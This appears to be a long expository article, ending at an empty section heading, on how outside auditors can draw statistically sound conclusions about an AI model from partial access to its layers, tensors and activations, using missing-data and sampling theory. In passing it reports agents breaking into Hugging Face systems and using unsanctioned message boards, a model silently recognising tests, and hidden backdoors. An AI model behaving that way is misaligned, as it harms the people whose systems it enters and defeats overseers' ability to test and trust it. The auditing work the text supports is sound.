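# Drawing conclusions about whole AI models from partial access to their weights and activations

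## What a model consists of and what an outside auditor may see of it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model by a person or body outside the organisation that trained it (the developer). The developer controls access to the model, and auditors seldom see all of it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute these limits to trade secrets, privacy and cybersecurity. Some of the limits are set by law. For example, California's consumer privacy statute lets businesses leave trade secrets out of the risk assessments it requires. An auditor who has seen part of a model therefore has to work out what the findings imply about the rest.

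A developer might ask an auditor whether an 80-layer language model is safe, but share only the numbers that three of the layers produced while the model answered a few thousand prompts. A layer is one of the successive stages through which the model processes its input. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a similar audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using Llama-3.3 70B, a model whose internals Meta has made public. They first gave the simulated auditor the layer 97% of the way through the model, then added the layers at 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20%. After three steps, the auditor has roughly layers 72, 76 and 78, and nothing from the first 71. Goyal and colleagues only wanted to know whether a given reply was a lie. Judging whether a model is safe involves several questions, and three layers near the output may be enough to answer one of them but useless for another.

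### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each list has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, according to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The lists then pass through that model's 80 layers, one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately.

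Neither part replaces the list. Each computes a correction of the same length and adds it on. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give equations for the step that come down to

*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

where *h*(*l*) is the list that enters layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is the attention part's addition and *m*(*l*) is the feed-forward part's. After 80 layers the list is the original lookup plus 160 additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The output step comes last. The model rescales the final list and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token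 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

Because of the running sum, even one late layer can give an auditor traces of most of the network. Whatever layer 10 added is still in the list at layer 72 unless some layer in between cancelled it. Cancelling does seem to happen, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that clear earlier contributions by adding their negative. An auditor who has the lists from just before and just after a layer can subtract one from the other to recover exactly what that layer added. But subtracting the list at 60% depth from the list at 80% gives only the total of what about 16 layers added, and infinitely many combinations of additions would produce the same total.

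The layers also differ from one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the running sum and found that it drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. They also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of later layers, but it affected the model's prediction as much as skipping an early one. Most of these measurements rest on only ten school mathematics problems, though the team repeated the main analyses on other Llama and Qwen models.

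Several recent language models keep more than one running sum. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, known as hyper-connections. A few parallel sums, typically up to four, run through the network, and each layer takes in one weighted mixture of them. An auditor who receives "the activations at layer 40" of such a model needs to ask whether that means all the sums or only the mixture, because the auditor cannot recover the separate sums from the mixture.

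### Weights, activations and levels of access

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. They are grouped into named blocks called tensors. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each of the 80 layers has seven large matrices (four for attention and three for the feed-forward part), for a total of 560. One feed-forward matrix in one layer is a single tensor measuring 8,192 by 28,672, or about 235 million weights.

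Activations are the numbers the model produces inside its layers while it processes an input, so they exist only for inputs that someone has run. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 655 million of them in the running sum alone. Each coordinate of a layer's activations is called a neuron.

Anyone who has all the weights can compute every activation for any prompt. Activations from a few thousand prompts, however, show what the weights did on those prompts but not what they would do on others. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that activations together with gradients (measures of how a result would change if each internal number changed slightly) could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, or in the extreme case the weights themselves. This risk is one reason developers withhold them.

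*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines three levels of access to an AI model, using names from software testing. With black-box access an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. With white-box access the auditor can see all the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and testing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often work at the black-box end of this range and a developer's own staff at the white-box end.

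Researchers define these labels inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared taxonomy. "Grey-box" is the least informative of the three terms for drawing conclusions about a whole model, because it covers both an auditor who can see 3 layers and one who can see 79, and doesn't specify which layers they see. Proposals for graded access levels partly address this problem.

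### Ways a view can be partial

The simplest form of partial access is seeing only some of a model's layers, and what an auditor can conclude depends on which ones. Much work on model internals uses probes, small models trained to detect a property, such as lying, from another model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In early layers the probes did about as well as chance. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, above 90% in the best cases, and fell slightly towards the end. An auditor who saw only the early layers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that these models carry no internal sign of deception. Goyal and colleagues score their lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative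 one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A developer can also limit access to particular tensors, for example by showing the attention matrices and withholding the feed-forward ones, or to a subset of neurons. A subset is hard to interpret if it comes from the running sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate that whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, so a single coordinate of the sum has no fixed meaning. Inside the feed-forward part, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out such a rotation and makes single neurons more natural units to sample.

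Developers also limit the prompts auditors can run and the records they can see. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and that virtually all the data came from a single week, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

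Sometimes the auditor gets a summary in place of the raw values. For their own probes, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a reply and projected the result down to 256 numbers. They also reduced the token probabilities to eight numbers. Averaging shrinks a signal present at only one of 200 tokens to a two-hundredth of its size. A summary can also be as short as an attestation. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to rely on that assurance without seeing the results.

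The model an auditor examines may also differ from the one the public will use. Developers can offer a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training, or a helpful-only variant, which never went through the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Both are useful, and a helpful-only variant gives a better idea of what the model could do without its safeguards. But a finding about either one may not hold for the released model, so an auditor has to justify applying it there.

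Limited time also restricts what auditors can learn. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues observe, however, that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators end up with a version unlike the final one.

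### Sampling prompts and sampling parts

Most of these cases combine sampling of prompts with sampling of parts of the model, and an auditor should keep the two separate. If the activations are laid out in a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every part of the model, running more prompts adds rows but doesn't fill in missing columns.

Standard statistical methods work well for sampling rows, which are prompts. An auditor who can query the model can draw prompts at random from a defined pool and draw more if the estimate is too rough, since the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number drawn. Sampling columns, which are parts of the model, is harder because there is only one model, its 80 layers all differ, each layer depends on the ones before it, and the developer usually picks which to show. Recording layers 72, 76 and 78 on a million prompts gives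 a very precise description of those three layers, but whether any of it extends to layer 30 depends on why layer 30 is missing, a question that missing-data theory addresses. Weights have no rows because they do not vary with the prompt, so an auditor who examines weights is sampling only columns.

### Four kinds of target

An audit's target quantity is the fact about the whole model that the audit tries to establish. The kind of target determines how much an auditor can conclude from partial access.

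Some targets are averages over parts of the model, such as the average size of a layer's addition to the running sum across all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. An auditor can make an unbiased estimate of this average, with a margin of error, from a few layers drawn at random. If the layers all come from just past the middle, the estimate will be too low, because the additions are smaller there, as Csordás and colleagues found, and the auditor could not detect the error from those layers alone.

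An auditor can estimate an average over a model's outputs without seeing its internals. One example is the fairness gap that Goyal and colleagues estimate, which is the difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group of people and its average prediction for another. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of queries. With yes-or-no predictions, 100 queries split evenly between the groups give a standard error of at most 0.1 on the gap, and 10,000 queries reduce it to at most 0.01. The auditor does have to trust that the reported outputs are the model's real ones. A developer could run a different input and report that result instead, and Goyal and colleagues use a separate test to catch this.

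An auditor may also want to know whether a model contains something rare. The standard example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One confirmed instance proves that a backdoor exists, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is none. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 random prompts will miss it about nine times in ten. If the only trace of the backdoor is in one of 80 layers, eight layers drawn at random will also miss it nine times in ten. Both calculations are optimistic, because whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests detect unreliably, which they attribute to the huge number of possible inputs.

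The hardest target is the function that the whole network computes, meaning its output for every possible input. An auditor must establish this when asked to confirm that the model on sale behaves identically to the one that passed the tests. The effects of missing parts do not average out, so an auditor with the weights of 79 out of 80 layers still cannot rule out that the missing layer adds something to the running sum that reverses the answer. The function also depends on the connections between layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights describes how much of the earlier layer's addition the later one picks up, and eight layers out of 80 contain only 28 of the 3,160 pairs. Activations partly make up for missing weights, because the final list of numbers and the output matrix together determine the model's prediction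 exactly, but only for prompts that somebody has run.

The question "Is the model safe?" involves several of these at once. The rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is an average over outputs, while the claim that it has no backdoors is a claim of absence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) raises another worry, that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers and stands to gain from wider access, and some of its evidence comes from its own work with OpenAI. The most telling figures here, though, are Anthropic's. In the company's Mythos Preview model, probes and related tools found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. An auditor with layers 72, 76 and 78 might estimate the unspoken rate quite well, provided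 that a probe works at that depth, but could not rule out a backdoor from those layers.

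## Missing-data and sampling theory applied to the parts of a model

Statisticians have studied how to judge a whole from some of its parts for about a century, mostly with crops, households, voters and patients. Their results also apply to an AI model if one treats its layers, tensors or neurons as the population. An auditor has values for only some members of that population. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on how many parts are visible and, often more, on how they were chosen.

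### Why a part is missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps in a dataset. Likelihood and Bayesian methods allow this if the data are "missing at random" and the parameters of that process are distinct from the ones under study. Methods based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples also require the data to be "observed at random". According to Rubin, these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. Statisticians now usually sort missing data into three cases, according to what one would need to know to predict the gaps.

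Data are missing completely at random when nothing in the data, observed or missing, helps predict which values are missing. Suppose an auditor picks eight of a model's 80 layers at random and receives exactly those. The eight differ from the other 72 only by chance, so the average of a measurement across them is an unbiased estimate of its average across all 80.

Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed facts. The name is misleading because some values can be much more likely to be missing than others. Suppose a developer limits the volume of files it sends by releasing each attention matrix with a probability of 1/2 and each feed-forward matrix, which is larger, with a probability of only 1/10. If the architecture is public, the auditor knows the type and size of every matrix, including those withheld. A plain average over the released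 matrices will give too much weight to attention, but the auditor can correct it because the developer chose at random within each type.

Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for the observed data. In an audit, this would happen if the developer's staff inspected all 80 layers of a model and withheld those in which their own probes detected deception. The layers the auditor received would then appear free of deception. A developer could also do this unintentionally, for example by withholding layers that contain trade secrets, if the deception happened to be in the same layers.

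If a developer says it chose three layers at random and hands over layers 72, 76 and 78, an auditor can calculate that three random layers would all fall among the last nine only about once in a thousand draws. That is a good reason to doubt that the choice was random. But the auditor can't check whether the withheld layers differ from visible ones of the same type, size and depth, because the comparison needs the withheld values. The auditor can therefore use the visible data as evidence against "missing completely at random", but not to determine whether layers are missing at random or not at random.

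*FLOSS* (2025) restates the standard result that unbiased inference is impossible without assumptions when data are missing not at random, and gives an example of a helpful assumption. The paper studies federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model together. Users may stop sharing data if the model serves them badly, so whether their data are missing can depend on what the data contain. The paper assumes that the data affect participation only through users' satisfaction, which they can report, and uses these reports to estimate how likely each user was to take part. An auditor could try something similar with a log of the developer's reasons for withholding each layer, but the result would depend on the log being complete and truthful.

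Even a small amount of missing data can greatly distort an audit if it is unevenly distributed. *Access Denied* (2025) examines audits that compare how an algorithm treats different groups. When only 1% of values were missing among the underprivileged group, 72% of the estimated metrics stayed within the baseline interval in one access scenario, but only 25% did in another, where the auditor used a replica of the model. Some of the shortfall in the second scenario probably comes from its smaller audit sample.

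### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard correction for parts with unequal chances of selection. Each part *k* has a value *y*(*k*) and an inclusion probability *π*(*k*), which is the chance that it ends up among the parts the auditor sees. The estimate of the total over the whole population is

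*T* = sum of *y*(*k*) / *π*(*k*) over the visible parts.

Part *k* enters the sum with probability *π*(*k*) and contributes *y*(*k*) / *π*(*k*) when it does. It therefore contributes *y*(*k*) on average, so the expected value of the sum is the true total. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden describe the weight 1/*π*(*k*) as the number of units in the population that the visible unit represents.

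Suppose the developer who limits file volume is sharing Llama 3 70B, which has 320 attention matrices and 240 feed-forward matrices. The auditor would receive about 160 attention matrices and 24 feed-forward ones. If 8 of the 160 and 3 of the 24 are defective, the unweighted defect rate is 11 out of 184, or 6%. But each attention matrix received represents two in the full model, and each feed-forward matrix represents ten, so the estimated total is 8 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 46 defective matrices out of 560, or 8.2%.

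The method breaks down when a part has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a value that never enters the sum. Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, state that this "precludes unbiased estimation of totals". Suppose a developer draws ten layers at random, but only from the first 40 of a model's 80. Each of those 40 has an inclusion probability of 1/4, so the weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the total for the first half of the model only. An auditor who doesn't know about the restriction would use 10/80 as the probability and give each sampled layer a weight of 8 instead of 4. The result would on average be twice the total for the first half. If the auditor were measuring the size of each layer's addition relative to the running sum, that would be too high for the whole model, given the drop near the middle that Csordás and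 colleagues measured.

A rule for withholding tensors can depend only on facts the auditor can see and still leave the auditor with no examples of one type of matrix. If the developer withholds every tensor with more than 100 million weights, the missing tensors are missing at random in Rubin's sense, but they include all the feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 70B. Any conclusion about those matrices has to come from a theory of how they relate to the attention matrices.

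A margin of error also requires that every pair of parts have some chance of being sampled together. Suppose an auditor of an 80-layer model picks a random starting point among the first ten layers and then takes every tenth layer. Every layer has the same chance of being chosen, so the estimated total is unbiased, but layers 5 and 6 can never both be in the sample. Aronow and Samii show that the usual variance estimate then equals, on average, the true variance plus an extra term. That term is the product of the two values in each pair that can never appear together, summed over all such pairs. If no value is negative, the extra term cannot be negative, so the margin of error is, if anything, too wide, which is the more cautious error. If the values have mixed signs, it may be too narrow.

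Pairs of layers also matter because much of what a model does depends on how one layer's output feeds a later layer. If an auditor draws eight of 80 layers at random, any given pair has a 0.89% chance (8/80 × 7/79) of being visible. Each of the 28 visible pairs then represents about 113 pairs in the full model. The auditor can use them to estimate a total over all pairs, but the estimate will be very rough.

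### Layers and tensor types as strata

A random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, especially when it contains only a few layers. Stratified sampling reduces this risk. The auditor divides the population into groups of similar members, called strata, and samples at random within each one. To estimate the overall average, the auditor multiplies each stratum's sample average by that stratum's share of the population and adds up the results.

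Rao (2005), in *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice*, traces the theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Surveyors at the time often hand-picked samples that matched the population on known characteristics. Neyman showed that stratified random sampling is preferable, because hand-picked samples can perform badly when the surveyor's assumptions are wrong. Choosing samples for convenience can also mislead. Rao recounts that temporary investigators in early Indian crop surveys moved so quickly from place to place that they could measure only the fields ready for harvest that day. An auditor with one week who takes whichever layers the developer can export in time has the same problem.

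Strata are useful for sampling a model because its layers are not interchangeable. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, an older 24-layer model, by copying one layer's weights over another's and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for similarity, in 98 pairs. Nearly all the closest matches were among layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0), within a looser cluster of layers 3 to 12. The divergence for layers 0 and 1 was 2.60. Garcia also describes the last layer as highly specialised, with a divergence above 2 in every pair, but the paper also states that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs passed the similarity test and only the first failed, which would mean that the last layer passed when paired with its neighbour.

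*No Free Swap* also shows that the similarity between layers depends on the test. Garcia looked for the layer of Qwen3-8B that one could delete with the least harm. Layer 7 was the best candidate by a measure of how alike the layers' activations are, and deleting it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Layer 17 was the best candidate when Garcia exchanged layers' positions and compared the outputs, and deleting it raised perplexity by 2.5%. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gives more support for using activations. It reports that, in the same model, the blocks of layers that one can skip or repeat closely match the groups with similar activations, although this result covers one model on one benchmark. It is probably safest to form strata using a property close to the one the audit is about.

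Csordás and colleagues found a sharp natural boundary near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, most of the first half tends to erase what is already in the running sum, while the second half strengthens it. They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper, separately trained one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. An auditor might therefore use a smaller public model to decide where to draw depth bands in a larger closed one.

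Weight statistics also vary with tensor type. *AlphaDecay* (2025) found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens attention draws on, concentrate more of their effect in a few directions than the feed-forward matrices do. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports that the distribution of weight values differs markedly among the four attention matrices but much less among the three feed-forward matrices. The trend with depth also depends on tensor type. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) examined eleven GPT-2-style models that differed in size, language and training text, and found that the overall magnitude of the matrices that write to the running sum rose almost linearly with depth, while the other matrices showed weaker trends. Garbers and Oh read some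 of these patterns off plots without testing them separately, and it is not known whether they hold in larger, newer models.

An auditor could sort the 560 matrices of Llama 3 70B by their seven types and four depth bands, which makes 28 strata of 20 matrices each. Drawing two matrices at random from each stratum gives a sample of 56, a tenth of the total. If the auditor instead drew 56 at random from the whole set, each stratum would have a 12% chance of being missed, and on average about three of the 28 would be. The auditor needs at least two matrices per stratum to calculate a margin of error, because estimating the variation within a stratum requires comparing matrices from it.

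Neyman showed that, when every unit takes the same effort to examine, an estimate is most precise if the number drawn from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its values. Suppose the standard deviation is three times as large in the first 40 layers of a model as in the last 40. An auditor who can examine eight layers should then draw six from the first half and two from the second, which makes the variance of the estimate 22% lower than drawing four from each. The auditor needs a rough idea of the standard deviations beforehand. Rao describes another of Neyman's designs that helps with this, two-phase sampling, which takes an easy measurement on a large sample and a harder one on a smaller sample. For example, a developer might agree to report the total size of every matrix but release only a few in full.

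Rao also notes that business surveys put the largest firms in a "take-all" stratum and examine every one, because a few firms can account for much of the total. A model's first and last layers are good candidates for such a stratum, as are any very important individual weights.

All of these methods estimate averages and totals, but some properties of a model are neither. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) found that refusal of harmful requests depends mostly on feed-forward weights, particularly in a mid-depth block. They also found that the effects of separate blocks are not additive, so no weighted sum over layers would capture refusal.

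### Searching for rare parts

When the auditor wants to know whether any layer is odd, say because it contains the trace of a backdoor, the calculation is different. Let *N* be the number of layers, *D* the number of odd ones and *n* the number that the auditor draws by lot. The chance of missing all the odd ones is the number of ways to choose *n* layers from the *N* − *D* normal ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all *N*. For 80 layers this gives:

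| Odd layers among 80 | Chance that 8 random layers include at least one | Random layers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 76 |
| 2 | 19% | 62 |
| 4 | 35% | 42 |
| 10 | 67% | 20 |

A small random sample is a reasonable way to find a widespread fault but will probably miss an isolated one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single odd layer, the auditor would need to inspect almost every layer. The figures assume that the auditor recognises every odd layer inspected. If the inspection method catches only half of them, the chance in the top row falls from 10% to 5%, and even access to all 80 layers would give only a 50% chance of finding a single odd one. Random selection also matters, because if the developer chooses the eight layers and knows where the odd one is, the chance of finding it may be zero.

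Auditors often find nothing in a search and must then judge how strong that evidence is. Doctors have a quick method for this, called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. The rule works because an event with probability *p* fails to occur in *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*.

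The rule works well for prompts. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a defined pool produce no harmful reply, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate in that pool is at most one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million prompts.

The rule of three is too rough for layers. Eypasch and colleagues give it for *n* above 30, and for eight clean layers it would put the upper limit at 37.5% anomalous. For a model with 80 layers, exact counting puts the limit at 23 anomalous layers, or 29%. With that many, eight randomly chosen layers would still all be clean in more than one draw out of 20. An auditor who reports "eight layers examined, no anomalies" has therefore not excluded the possibility that more than a quarter of the model's layers are anomalous.

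Some statisticians object to reporting only an upper limit. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that analysts should state what they already believe about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the data. They warn that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. For the eight clean layers, the expected share of odd layers is 10% if every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, but 5.6% under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can mislead later decisions. For example, a model with no failures in 300 prompts has an upper limit of 1%, while one with two failures in 3,000 has a limit of about 0.2%. A regulator who ranked models by this limit would rank the first one lower just because it had been tested less. The argument is good where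 there is a track record, but auditors have little experience of how often developers' models contain backdoors, so any prior for that would be close to a guess.

### Why a large share of a model can mislead

It seems natural that an auditor who sees half of a model's neurons must know more than one who sees a few hundred. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that this may be wrong. Meng started from a question that an agency had asked: whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The answer is an exact formula for the error of an average:

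visible average − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of parts that are visible and *σ* is the standard deviation of the value over all parts. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, over all parts, between the value and an indicator that equals 1 for visible parts and 0 for the rest.

The derivation starts from the visible average, which is the mean of indicator times value, divided by the mean of the indicator, *f*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of indicator and value, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, which here are *σ* for the value and √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for the indicator. Dividing their product by *f* gives the formula. It holds however the parts were chosen, provided the visible values are genuine.

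Under random sampling, *ρ* is typically about 1/√(*N* − 1) in size, so it shrinks as the population grows. When someone chooses the parts in another way, *ρ* need not shrink. Meng expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. It is at most *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*². With half the population visible (*f* = 0.5) and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1/0.0025, or 400. For the same *f* and *ρ*, this limit is the same whether a model has ten thousand neurons or ten billion.

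A correlation of 0.05 between whether a neuron is shown and whether it responds to a topic is easy to produce. Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million feed-forward neurons (28,672 in each of 80 layers). Suppose, for illustration, that half of them respond to some topic, and that the developer shows 47.5% of the ones that do and 52.5% of the ones that don't. The correlation is then −0.05, and the auditor finds that 47.5% of the visible neurons respond, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. With 1.15 million visible neurons, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so the auditor would report the wrong figure as very precise. The error is about 76 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. Meng warns that, when a sample is biased like this, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

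Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as informative as a random sample of about 400.

The effect is weaker for layers than for neurons because a model has far fewer layers. With 80 layers, random selection typically produces a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, so a correlation of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from chance. But a developer who picks individual layers can produce much larger correlations. Suppose that 8 of 80 layers are defective and the developer shows 40, all of them clean. The correlation between being shown and being defective is then −0.33, and the 40 layers are about as informative as eight chosen at random.

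*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), discussing Meng's work, explains that an average from a 99% sample has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased, but that this does not hold for a sample that has many items yet covers only a small share of the whole. With 79 of 80 layers visible, the factor √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 0.11, compared with 1 when half are visible.

An auditor cannot use Meng's formula to calculate the error from the visible parts alone, because every visible part has an indicator of 1 and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Meng suggests using the correlation from similar cases where the true values later became known, as they do after an election. An auditor could apply the developer's stated rule for withholding parts to a model with public weights and calculate the correlation there. This would capture the effect of the rule, but not of any private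 reasons behind it. The formula also covers only averages, whereas a search for the single worst layer concerns a maximum or minimum. According to Meng, how to define a data defect index for a maximum or minimum is an open problem.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who knows nothing about how the developer chose the visible parts can still put limits on an average across the whole model. The economist Charles Manski derived worst-case bounds for such situations in 1990. The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) sets out the reasoning for studies of treatments, where nobody can observe how untreated people would have fared with treatment. The overall average is the average among the visible cases times their share, plus the average among the missing cases times theirs. Only the average among the missing cases is unknown. Setting it to its lowest and highest possible values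 gives the lower and upper limits on the overall average.

Suppose an auditor sees 60 of a model's 80 layers and all 60 are clean. The clean share of the whole model is then at least 75%, if the other 20 are all defective, and at most 100%, if they are all clean. Testing the 60 visible layers on more prompts cannot narrow these bounds. For a share, the distance between the bounds always equals the share of parts that are missing, so if the auditor saw only eight layers, all clean, the bounds would be 10% and 100%. The method requires a lowest and a highest possible value for each missing part. The size of a layer's addition to the running sum has no natural maximum, so an auditor could give only a lower bound for its average.

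Suppose the auditor had instead drawn the same 60 layers at random. If the model had three defective layers, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only 1.4% of the time. If it had two, the sample would miss both 6% of the time. The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most two layers are defective, so at least 97.5% are clean. The observed data are the same in both cases, and the lower bound on the share of clean layers rises from 75% to 97.5% only because the auditor knows the layers were chosen at random.

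Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the position that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process. One can report every value compatible with the data and the assumptions one is willing to defend, rather than add assumptions until a single value remains. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review by Francesca Molinari, describes the large literature that has grown from this approach. Wide worst-case bounds are easier to justify in an audit than in most economic research, because a developer with something to hide might really produce the worst case. The usual complaint about such bounds is that they are too wide to be useful, and a regulator can do little with a finding that between 10% and 100% of a model is clean.

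### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is a middle course between assuming that the missing parts resemble the visible ones and assuming nothing about them. The auditor varies the assumption and reports how the conclusion changes. Suppose 6 of the 60 visible layers are defective, and the 20 withheld layers are *k* times as likely to be defective as the visible ones. The estimated share of defective layers in the whole model is then (6 + 2*k*)/80, which is 10% if *k* is 1, 12.5% if *k* is 2 and 20% if *k* is 5. If the regulator's limit is 15%, the model passes as long as *k* is below 3. People who disagree about the developer's motives can then argue about whether a threefold difference is plausible, which is a more concrete question than whether to trust the audit.

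When all 60 visible layers are clean, the observed defect rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so the auditor instead varies the number of defective layers among the 20 withheld ones. The claim that at least 95% of the model is clean holds if at most four of those are defective. For neurons, Meng's correlation is the natural quantity to vary. In the example with half of the neurons visible, the estimate is off by 0.5 percentage points at a correlation of 0.01 and by 2.5 points at 0.05.

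The auditor can also assume that the withheld layers are at least as bad as the visible ones, without assuming how much worse they are. This is plausible because a developer who chooses which layers to show will probably not withhold the cleaner ones. Under this assumption, the bounds on the defective share in the first example narrow from 7.5–32.5% to 10–32.5%. The gain is modest, and it rules out only the most favourable cases. Ruling out the worst cases requires assuming that the developer is not hiding much, which is the assumption the auditor has the least evidence for.

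Examining the visible parts cannot confirm such assumptions, or the claims that the withheld layers resemble visible ones of the same type and depth, that *ρ* is small, and that *k* is below 3. Some of them become unnecessary if the auditor runs the lottery after the developer has fixed the weights, because the auditor then knows the inclusion probabilities and does not have to infer them from the developer's account. The developer must then hand over whatever the lottery selects, since a single refusal brings back the problem of layers withheld for what they contain. The auditor also needs some way to check that the files are the model's real weights or activations, because weighting and bounds both rely on the visible values being genuine.

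## Measuring a layer from a random subset of its neurons

Some measurements of a layer depend on how its neurons vary together, such as how many independent patterns of activity it contains, or whether two models represent the same prompts in the same way. The usual formulas for these measurements give biased answers even when the auditor chooses both prompts and neurons at random, and the bias can be large.

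Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, because they can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region and show an animal only a few of the possible images. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) treats a recording as a table with *P* rows, one for each stimulus, and *Q* columns, one for each neuron. It assumes that this table is a random submatrix of a far larger, unobserved one, with rows and columns drawn independently. An auditor who runs 1,000 random prompts and receives the values of 100 random neurons from one layer has the same kind of table.

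### Counting a layer's dimensions

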